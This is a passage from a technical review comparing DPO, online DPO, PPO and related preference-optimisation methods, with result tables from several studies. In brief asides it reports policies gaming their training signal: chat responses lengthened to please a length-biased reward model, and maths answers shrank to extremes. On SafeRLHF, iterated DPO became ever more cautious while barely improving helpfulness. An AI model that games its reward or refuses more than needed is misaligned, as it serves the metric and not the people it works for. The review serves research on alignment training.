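The new responses need no labels because the KL estimate uses only the two models' probabilities. HyPO therefore combines the original labels as scorer, continuous fresh samples and a DPO-type optimiser, which fills an otherwise empty cell of the grid. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) has a similar name but describes a method that collects preference labels for its new samples.

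Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the forum-post summaries that Swamy and colleagues later used, with GPT-4 as judge and three seeds.

| Pythia policy | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Fresh samples thus helped without a reward model or any new labels. The gain at 2.8B is much larger than the variation between seeds, and the gain at 1.4B is about two standard errors. On Llama 3 8B, with only the last four layers trained, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 28.4 for DPO and 30.7 for HyPO.

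The DPO baseline was probably weak. Swamy and colleagues tuned plain offline DPO much more, and it scored higher than HyPO at both model sizes on the same task, though they used GPT-4o as the judge. The comparison also uses only one setting per method, so a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping might have given DPO some of the same gain.

HyPO still scored below published PPO results on this task. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain everything and suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better. Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on HyPO, later cited this shortfall as evidence that poor KL control is only part of the explanation. They add that online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy isn't useful.

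### Predictions and the tests so far

Under the capacity theory, limiting the policy should favour the two-stage route, and limiting the reward model should favour DPO. Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with a public harmlessness model as the gold scorer. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer. Both predictions held in comparisons with online DPO. However, reinforcement learning in the limited-policy test used the gold scorer directly, so that test skipped learning a reward model.

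When neither network is limited, the theory predicts that reinforcement learning and online DPO will perform equally well. But reinforcement learning did better, and its advantage was greater when the rewards were larger. Shi and colleagues attribute this to online DPO's loss, which approximates the true objective poorly when rewards are large.

The sample-efficiency theorem predicts that explicit reward models have their biggest advantage when preference pairs are few. Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs and compared them as scorers. The explicit ones pulled ahead as the data shrank, as predicted. But in a similar test by Swamy and colleagues, the gap between policies didn't grow as the data shrank.

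If data coverage explains the difference, DPO should drift increasingly further from the reference model than HyPO as both train, and Song and colleagues found this over five passes through the data. Offline training should also catch up with online training once its data include the responses an online policy visits. Tang and colleagues supplied such data through shuffled replay, which helped little when they trained with the IPO loss but nearly closed the gap when they used Best-of-2.

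A more direct test would remove one kind of response from a real preference dataset and check whether DPO starts to produce it while PPO doesn't. Song and colleagues removed responses only in their simulations.

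## Same samples, different scorer

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they left open how well it generalises beyond its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward. Later experiments tested this by training explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward on the same preference pairs, then using both to rank the same responses. Explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar responses better, by about three points of accuracy in the broadest comparison, while on familiar data the two are often level. A better scorer seems to do little for a policy that trains on a fixed set of familiar responses, but it matters more once the policy generates new ones.

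### Accuracy on the training pairs

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy scorers agreed with the gold labels on roughly 70 to 90% of the training pairs, depending on the task. The offline policies were the same size as the scorers and trained on the same pairs, but their implicit rewards were higher for the better response at most about 70% of the time.

These figures only measure how well each model fitted its training data, so Tang and colleagues also tested the scorers on responses from an online run, which neither had seen. The proxies were still clearly more accurate than the offline policies, but their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

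Part of that lead may arise because the proxy takes both responses as input together, whereas an implicit reward scores each response alone. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would have been more careful with a reward model that also scored one response at a time. They suspect that ranking by the likelihoods of two whole responses is harder to learn than predicting one number.

Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to how well a policy wrote. Tang and colleagues found little relation between ranking accuracy and win rate among checkpoints of the same offline run. The online policies wrote the best responses but ranked just under 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, no better than chance. An online policy trains on pairs that keep changing as it improves, so it never gets good at ranking any fixed set.

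This finding is about policies used as classifiers. Tang and colleagues never trained two policies on the same samples with different scorers, so the finding doesn't settle whether a more accurate scorer would train a better policy.

### One score or a sum over tokens

Swamy and colleagues removed the side-by-side advantage by comparing scorers that all rate one summary at a time. They trained each scorer from the same Pythia checkpoints on the same pairs. They tested the explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a reference-free version of the implicit reward that adds up the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens.

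On held-out pairs, the explicit reward model gave the raters' choices the highest probability, followed by the reference-free reward and then DPO's reward. The order was the same in best-of-$N$ tests as $N$ grew, whether the samples came from the SFT model or from an offline DPO policy. Scoring token by token and subtracting the reference each made the scorer worse.

The probability a scorer assigns to the raters' choices is an imperfect measure because it depends on $\beta$ as well as on the ranking. A scorer that ranks every pair correctly, but by tiny margins, still gives each choice a probability near 50%. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

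Differences in training could explain some of the gap. The explicit model's learning rate was ten times that of the implicit scorers, and its batches were half the size, so it took twice as many steps in one pass over the data. Swamy and colleagues chose the low rate because it made DPO policies perform better. A higher rate might have improved the policies' scoring while making the text they generate worse, so this comparison may understate how well implicit rewards can score responses.

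Using DPO's implicit reward to pick among a DPO policy's own samples still raised the win rate, so the scores contained information that the policy's ordinary output didn't reflect. The explicit reward model picked significantly better samples, though.

### New prompts and new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made a comparison that was fairer to the implicit reward. They tuned the learning rate and number of passes separately for each kind of scorer, along with $\beta$ for the implicit one, and kept the settings with the best validation accuracy. The implicit scorers trained for two passes over the data and the explicit ones for one.

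Lin and colleagues trained each scorer on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
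|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

The explicit and implicit reward models perform about equally well on familiar data. On the other datasets, the explicit model had the higher average for all nine combinations of model and training set. The gap was 3.7 points with Gemma 2B, 1.4 with Gemma 7B and 3.2 with Mistral 7B, so a larger model doesn't reliably close it.

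Some individual results go against the averages. For Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was ahead in four of the fifteen tests on unfamiliar datasets, by 1.3 points at most. The explicit model's largest lead was 5.0 points, when the models were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar. Lin and colleagues associate the largest drops with tests in which both the prompts and the responses had changed a lot.

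Two further tests separated those changes. One used UltraFeedback's prompts with new responses from Llama 3 8B, labelled by GPT-4. The other took scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both. The first test matters most for the comparison with PPO, because a policy in training keeps producing new responses even if its prompts stay the same.

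### Why rewording hurts an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out what a single training step does to the scores of other responses. An explicit reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, its internal representation of the prompt and response. If training changes only the weights, a step on one preference pair changes the score of another response $y$ in proportion to

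$$\langle h_y,\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

This is positive when the representation of $y$ is more aligned with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. The words in $y$ affect the change in score only through $h_y$, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change.

Implicit rewards work differently. If the training pairs always prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", each step raises the model's raw score for "Yes" and lowers its raw score for "No", but doesn't change the raw score of any other word. "Sure" and "Nope" therefore keep equal implicit rewards however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words that never appeared as answers in training. An explicit reward model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if "Sure" already has a representation close to that of "Yes". The proof assumes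 one-token training responses and fixed representations.

With longer responses, the implicit reward model can rank a paraphrased pair in the wrong order instead of scoring it as a tie. Raising the probability of a word in the chosen response tends to lower the probability of synonyms that could take its place, and lowering the probability of a word in the rejected response tends to raise that of its synonyms. A paraphrase of the chosen response can then lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it. This probably explains why the implicit models ranked only about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly in the simple agreement test.

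Razin and colleagues also ran more realistic tests, in which the representations could change during training. They trained both kinds of scorer from six Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
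|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the fifth row, both kinds of scorer had nearly perfect accuracy on RewardMATH, but the implicit scorers were close to chance on maths solutions from another source. The implicit scorers had apparently learned how RewardMATH's solutions are worded, but little about which solutions are correct.

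In the last row both scorers perform at about chance, so the implicit reward's slight lead isn't meaningful. The implicit reward has a real lead only on maths and code after training on chat data, by about 10 points. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for this and leave it to future work.

Lin and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Gemma 2B scorers on RewardBench, the benchmark that also supplied some of Razin and colleagues' maths and code pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% on the benchmark's reasoning questions and the implicit one 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward model scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%. The implicit reward model can compete on maths and code, but which scorer does better depends on the training data and probably on the model.

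The two papers' results also differ on familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues measured a gap of 10.6 points, while Lin and colleagues measured 1.7. They used different models and training setups, so it is hard to say where the difference comes from. The smaller gap at least shows that a well-tuned implicit reward need not be far behind on data similar to its training data.

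Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap. An implicit reward depends on the representations of unfinished responses, which might be misleading, so they trained explicit models on those representations too. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change accounted for the gap. This fits Swamy and colleagues' ranking, in which the reference-free reward did better than DPO's but worse than the explicit model.

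Explicit reward models may also help PPO by separating responses more widely. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, after adjusting for scale, their scores for two responses to the same prompt differed by 1.01 on average, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Razin and colleagues showed earlier that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a policy's responses. Online DPO wouldn't benefit in the same way, because it uses only the ranking.

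### Training on the scorer's labels

A more accurate scorer is only useful here if it leads to a better policy. The closest thing to a test with the samples held fixed is a side experiment by Swamy and colleagues on the summarisation task. It had two arms:

1. For the offline arm, the SFT model wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o picked the better one. DPO then trained a policy directly on these labels.
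2. For the reward-model arm, an explicit reward model learned from the GPT-4o labels. It ranked 25 new summaries of each post from the same SFT model, and DPO trained a policy on the best and worst of them.

When both policies trained on the SFT model's own summaries, they did about equally well. In the main experiment, the reward-model arm had clearly beaten offline DPO, but the offline policy had trained on summaries from a mixture of other models. This suggests that much of the earlier lead came from better-matched responses and little from the change of scorer.

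Two confounds could each have hidden a small difference between the scorers. Picking the best and worst of 25 summaries gives a sharper contrast than comparing two, which should have helped the reward-model arm. On the other hand, GPT-4o also judged the final summaries, so the offline policy trained directly on the judge's preferences, whereas in the main experiment its labels came from people.

Another way to use a reward model without fresh samples is to keep the dataset's responses and train the policy on the reward model's scores for them. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy to match its implicit reward margins to the explicit model's score differences, using the same squared loss as Distill DPO. The reward model scores every response once, before training starts, so training then takes about as much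 compute as ordinary DPO.

Fisch and colleagues expect this to help because of a flaw in DPO's loss. Suppose the dataset contains only the bread pair, with the starch answer chosen over the dry-air answer. A policy could then give the starch answer once in a million attempts, never give the dry-air answer, and otherwise produce unrelated text. Its implicit reward margin would be infinite, so its DPO loss would be zero, the lowest possible value. Raising $\beta$ can only slow the optimiser's progress towards this policy, not rule it out. Real datasets resemble this example more than they appear to, because most pairs have a single label and the policy has billions of parameters.

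If a reward model scores the two answers 1.3 and 0.3, the target is 1.0 instead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy reaches that target after a large but finite change, when the odds of starch over dry air are about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times what they were under the reference.

Even with this target, both answers can become rare, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on the same reward model, but only if the dataset contains sufficiently diverse responses. The extra responses don't need preference labels, because the reward model can score any text.

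Distillation also passes on the reward model's mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore developed a second version that uses a family of reward models, all reasonably consistent with the labels. It trains the policy to maximize its worst-case improvement across the family. In practice, this only requires adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss.

On ordinary preference data, both versions performed about as well as DPO. When the preference data were biased, distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO, especially with several reward models.

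Swamy and colleagues' side experiment and the distillation results both suggest that training the policy through a reward model, rather than directly on the labels, adds very little when the policy's training responses resemble those the reward model learned from and the labels are reasonably good. A better scorer alone therefore explains almost none of PPO's advantage in these two settings. The reward model's main benefit there was protection against skewed labels, which Ivison and colleagues' comparisons weren't designed to measure.

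### Ranking fresh samples

The results differ when the scorer has to rank new responses. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds of DPO on the policy's own samples. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and the scorer picked the best and worst. The scorer was either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the first DPO policy, both trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

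| Stage | Explicit scorer | Implicit scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| After offline DPO | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| After one round on its own samples | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| After two rounds | 13.9 | 11.1 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison because both scorers ranked samples from the same DPO policy. Fresh samples ranked by the implicit scorer gave a gain of 0.9 points. Ranking with the explicit scorer raised the gain to 3.5 points, so the better scorer accounted for 2.6 points, nearly three quarters of the total.

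That share is a rough estimate, because a win rate of this size on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about a point, and Lin and colleagues give only one result per setting. The split between the two causes is also not fixed. Without the fresh samples, the better scorer would have had nothing new to rank, and the side experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that it would then have contributed close to nothing.

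The implicit scorer was also at an unusual disadvantage in that first round because it was ranking outputs from the same policy that defined it. In theory, a policy trained to the optimum is already the best policy for its own implicit reward if the reference model and $\beta$ stay the same, so any gain has to come from departures from those conditions. A DPO model trained separately from the policy might be a better scorer.

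Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, tested this by running one online loop with three scorers. The loop mixes a few expensive gold labels with many cheap ones from the scorer:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The scorer labels the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair.
3. At regular intervals, the gold scorer labels a small selection of recent pairs. The scorer and the policy both train on these.

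Singhal and colleagues compared three scorers on four artificial tasks with known rewards: an explicit reward model, a separate DPO model trained only on the gold labels, and the policy itself. Every version started with 1,600 gold labels and received another 1,000 to 4,000 during training, depending on the task. The models were small, with 125 million parameters on three tasks and 1.3 billion on the fourth.

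| Task | What earns a high reward | Policy as its own scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Many different nouns in a 50-token text | Failed to converge |
| Word Collector | Many words from a list of 30 | Did poorly |
| Maths | Correct step-by-step arithmetic | Failed to converge |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that a larger model finds likely and a smaller one doesn't | Did best of the three |

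The explicit reward model and the separate DPO model performed about equally well overall, which weakens the idea that a scorer has to be explicit to be useful. On three of the four tasks, the important factor was keeping the scorer separate from the policy. A policy that labels its own samples trains on its own mistakes, and Singhal and colleagues think these noisy labels make it a less accurate scorer.

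The exception is Contrastive Distillation, whose gold reward is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, the same form as DPO's implicit reward. This similarity may help explain why the policy did well as its own scorer, but it can't be the whole reason, because the separate DPO model has the same form and didn't do as well.

Lin and colleagues found a clear advantage for the explicit scorer, while Singhal and colleagues found none. One likely reason is that Singhal and colleagues kept updating their scorers with gold labels for recent responses, so the scorers rarely scored text very different from their training data. Lin and colleagues froze theirs before the first round. The tasks also differ, and paraphrasing is unlikely to cause problems when the reward is a count of nouns.

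Fresh labels did make a large difference. When Singhal and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on 50,000 pairs and then froze it, its accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell as the policy trained, at times to about 50%. Regular gold labels kept accuracy above chance and sometimes improved it, with far fewer labels in total.

Explicit models may also learn faster from new labels. Singhal and colleagues took scorers trained on the same initial data, trained them further on 50 pairs of recent responses, and tested them on 250 other pairs. The explicit model's accuracy rose from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56% on Unique Nouns, while the DPO model's stayed at 44% and 54%. On Word Collector, neither model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points, which is within the noise for 250 pairs. The DPO model's unchanged accuracy on the first two tasks may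 only mean that its updates were too small to reorder any pairs, and Singhal and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive.

They also compared complete methods, using the larger budget of 50,000 labelled pairs and no new gold labels during training. The numbers are final gold rewards, and higher is better on every task.

| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Maths |
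|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a fixed explicit reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a fixed explicit reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all four tasks, even with a reward model that grew less accurate during training. PPO also used an explicit reward model and fresh samples, but it did worse than online DPO on all four tasks and worse than offline DPO on two. An explicit reward model and fresh samples were therefore not enough to guarantee a gain over offline DPO, and the optimiser also made a large difference.

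## Same reward model, different sampling and optimiser

When the scorer stays the same, DPO works much better on fresh samples than on a batch generated before training, and samples a few updates old work almost as well as fresh ones. The clearest evidence comes from 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One set used a learned reward model, and the other used a program that checks maths answers. The program gives correct feedback on every new response, so the maths results can't show what a learned reward model contributes.

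### Fresh samples scored by one reward model

For the chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A copy of the policy, called the generator, wrote the responses. Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model, scored them, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. The DPO runs differed only in $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. In the offline run, every response came from the starting model. On the earlier grid, these runs move from one fresh batch to continuous samples with the same scorer and loss.

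The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted win rates) and Arena-Hard, each with two judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 61.3 |
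| Semi-online DPO ($s = 5$) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 61.9 |
| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 60.9 |

(The published table has its two middle columns under each other's headings, which also slightly distorts the percentage gains in the paper's text.)

Fully online DPO beat offline DPO by 21.8 points on average. Refreshing the generator every ten updates achieved about seven eighths of that gain.

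The small prompt set may make offline training look worse than it is. With 32 prompts per update, the policy went through the set almost 50 times in 1,500 updates, and in the offline run the responses always came from the same older model. At $s = 10$ the generator changed about three times per pass. At $s = 100$ it would have stayed the same for three passes, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that setting too unstable to use.

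The gains are also specific to chat. The online DPO policy's accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The offline policy has no maths scores, so it is unclear whether fresh samples made the drop larger. Responses also grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Another run combined chat prompts scored by the reward model with maths problems scored by the checker. It reached 57.3% on Math500 and did slightly better on both chat benchmarks than training on chat alone.

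### Fresh samples marked by a checker

The maths experiments used about 257,000 problems with known answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on three test sets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 100$) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
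| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO was again the weakest method in the maths runs, but samples up to 100 updates old did as well as fresh ones. One likely reason is the larger problem set. A hundred updates of 64 problems each used only 6,400 problems, so the policy wasn't trained repeatedly on the same ones between refreshes. The maths runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for chat, which should keep the policy closer to its reference.

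Part of the maths gain may come from the reference model instead of the samples. The online and semi-online DPO runs replaced the reference whenever they refreshed the generator, while offline DPO kept the original one. Liu and colleagues recovered most of the online advantage just by refreshing the reference. The chat runs all kept a fixed reference, so reference updates can't explain their gap.

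On maths, refreshing the reference also kept answers from becoming too short. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct, so online DPO with a fixed reference learned to give extremely short answers, which lowered the reward on held-out problems.

### PPO on slightly old samples

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues tested whether PPO needs completely fresh samples, mainly because generating them is slow. Their standard run generated responses to 64 prompts and then made one update. The faster version generated responses to 512 prompts and spread them over eight updates, so the last update used samples from a policy seven updates old.

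| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Updates per batch | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

Training became five times faster and the score fell by 0.6 points. Ivison and colleagues conclude that PPO needs fully fresh samples to perform best. The drop is weak evidence for this, because their two published averages for the standard setup differ by 0.5 points. They also attribute the partial recovery in the last row to the extra responses, but that run made only four updates per batch, so its samples were fresher too.

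Their first attempt at larger batches failed for a reason specific to PPO. Like most implementations, theirs computed the policy's token probabilities and the value model's predictions only once per batch. With eight updates per batch, the predictions became outdated, the value model lagged behind, and training became badly unstable. Recomputing both before every update fixed this.

The fix also removed PPO's usual correction for old samples, the clipped ratio $\rho_t$. Recomputing the ratio's denominator just before the update makes the ratio always 1, so the clipping never applies. The 0.6 points are therefore the drop from using old samples with no correction, and that drop is still small.

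All these results agree with Tang and colleagues' replay test, in which a little shuffling of online data did no harm. How old the samples can be without doing harm probably depends on how fast the policy is changing.

### A language model as the live scorer

Guo and colleagues found a very large advantage for online DPO in 2024, but they changed the labeller as well as the samples. Their offline policy trained on human labels for existing responses, while the online policy trained on its own responses, labelled by the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters then compared the two policies.

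| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The samples were probably small, but the differences are too large to be noise. The summarisation figures, for example, are consistent with 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses. On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it by about step 4,000. Online training had the same advantage with two other DPO-type losses, IPO and SLiC.

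A four-way comparison on summarisation added two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one with a reward model trained on human labels and the other with a reward model trained on AI labels. Raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, and the two reinforcement learning policies' 6% and 3%, with 26% ties. Online DPO took its feedback directly from PaLM 2-L, while the reinforcement learning policies each relied on a separately trained reward model, so the result doesn't show that DPO's loss is better than reinforcement learning.

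A language model's preferences can also be changed with an instruction, whereas a reward model would normally have to be retrained. When Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and its responses were still better than the SFT model's.

The form of the feedback may also matter. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each response instead of choosing between two. They then trained the policy to imitate its own responses, with more weight on the better ones. This method beat both the method of Guo and colleagues and standard online reinforcement learning, and the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the pairwise choices did.

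### Online DPO against GRPO and PPO

With fresh samples, DPO's loss did about as well as GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. On chat, online DPO was ahead on three of the four measures and GRPO on the fourth. On maths, they were within a point of each other on all three test sets.

GRPO learns from every response it samples, but this gave it no advantage over DPO, which uses only two per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one, and another that adds GRPO's loss. Neither made a substantial difference. GRPO's settings mattered more. Its score on Math500 rose from 55.7 to 58.1 when it sampled eight responses per problem instead of four, then fell to 57.6 with twelve.

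GRPO has no value model, so this comparison is weaker evidence about PPO itself. Spangher et al. and Singhal et al. compared online DPO directly with PPO under the same learned reward model, and online DPO performed better.

The main evidence for PPO comes from Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which included a comparison with iterated DPO. Iterated DPO generates new responses only once per round, so its samples are staler than PPO's. The comparison therefore changes both the optimiser and the freshness of the samples.

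On HH-RLHF dialogue, DPO scored 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 on a separate reward model not used in training. By this measure, iteration closed more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. The differences were smaller in GPT-4's evaluations, where PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30% and iterated DPO by 36% to 28%, with the rest tied. Against the dataset's chosen responses, DPO and iterated DPO both won 55% of the time. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the 42–30 result as evidence that DPO can fall behind, and suggests online DPO as a possible remedy.

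PPO's lead was clearer on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. After four rounds, 99.9% of iterated DPO's responses were safe, about the same as PPO's, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with +4.47 for PPO from the same starting checkpoint. Iterated DPO had already reached 99.7% safe responses in the second round. In the last two rounds, its harmfulness score kept falling while its helpfulness barely improved, so the policy may have been learning to be ever more cautious. PPO also used a learned reward model but avoided this, and it isn't clear whether its optimiser or its fresher samples made the difference.

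### Code, where PPO's settings decide the result

For programming problems, Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model with test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other program. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

| Model size | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
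|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Iterated DPO made every model worse, while PPO helped the two larger ones. Iterated DPO's training pairs are a likelier cause than the scorer, because the tests used for scoring are nearly perfect. When none of the model's five sampled programs was correct, as happened for many problems, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so DPO often trained on code unlike the policy's own. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems in their maths experiments, which may be part of why DPO did well there.

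On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the 34B model produced meaningless fragments and solved none of the test problems after plain DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Iterated DPO solved 3.2%, the SFT model 15.2% and PPO 22.4%.

PPO's success on code depended heavily on three settings, which Xu and colleagues added one after another:

| PPO version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS competition | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
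|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| And a large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| And a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in a batch so that unusually large rewards don't produce unusually large updates. The moving reference is a running average of the policy's recent weights, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to the SFT model throughout training.

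Basic PPO was nearly as good as the final version on dialogue, but on introductory programming problems it solved less than half as many as the SFT model and far fewer than iterated DPO, which solved 34.2%. Testing only basic PPO would have ranked iterated DPO above PPO on these problems, the reverse of the final result.

Reinforcement learning methods can also score very differently with the same checker. In Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs on GSM8K, the GRPO-type loss that beat offline DPO was the best of three reinforcement learning methods. The other two scored 39.6% and 5.2%, well below offline DPO, although both figures come from checkpoints after the first epoch.

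*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a difference with a learned reward model. It compared GRPO with DPPO, which changes the rule limiting how far the policy can move in one update, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model for both. DPPO reached a higher reward, and did so faster, on both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The choice of optimiser clearly affected how well training increased that score, though a higher score from the reward model used in training doesn't prove that the responses were better.

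### When a DPO-type loss becomes reinforcement learning

In theory, online DPO and reinforcement learning are closely related. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that online DPO is equivalent to repeatedly refitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far and then switching to the policy that scores best under that model. The equivalence assumes exact optimisation and matching sets of policies and reward models. The paper doesn't extend it to approximate training, which every real run uses.

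Sun and colleagues, in their work on reward-aware preference optimisation, found a connection between the actual updates. It starts from the squared loss of Distill DPO. For two responses, a training step raises the log-probability of the first in proportion to

$$\big(\eta\, r_1 - \hat r_1\big) - \big(\eta\, r_2 - \hat r_2\big)$$

and lowers that of the second by the same amount. Each bracket is a response's reward minus its implicit reward, which is also its share of the KL penalty. In the bread example with $\eta = 1$, the starch answer has 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 and the dry-air answer has 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The step therefore pushes the starch answer up and the dry-air answer down, each with a weight of 0.5.

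If the current policy has just generated both responses, this is the update of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's penalised reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that the updates match for any number of responses. The same loss therefore gives a DPO-type method on fixed data and a reinforcement learning method on fresh samples. PPO does not fit this framework because it assigns credit to individual tokens.

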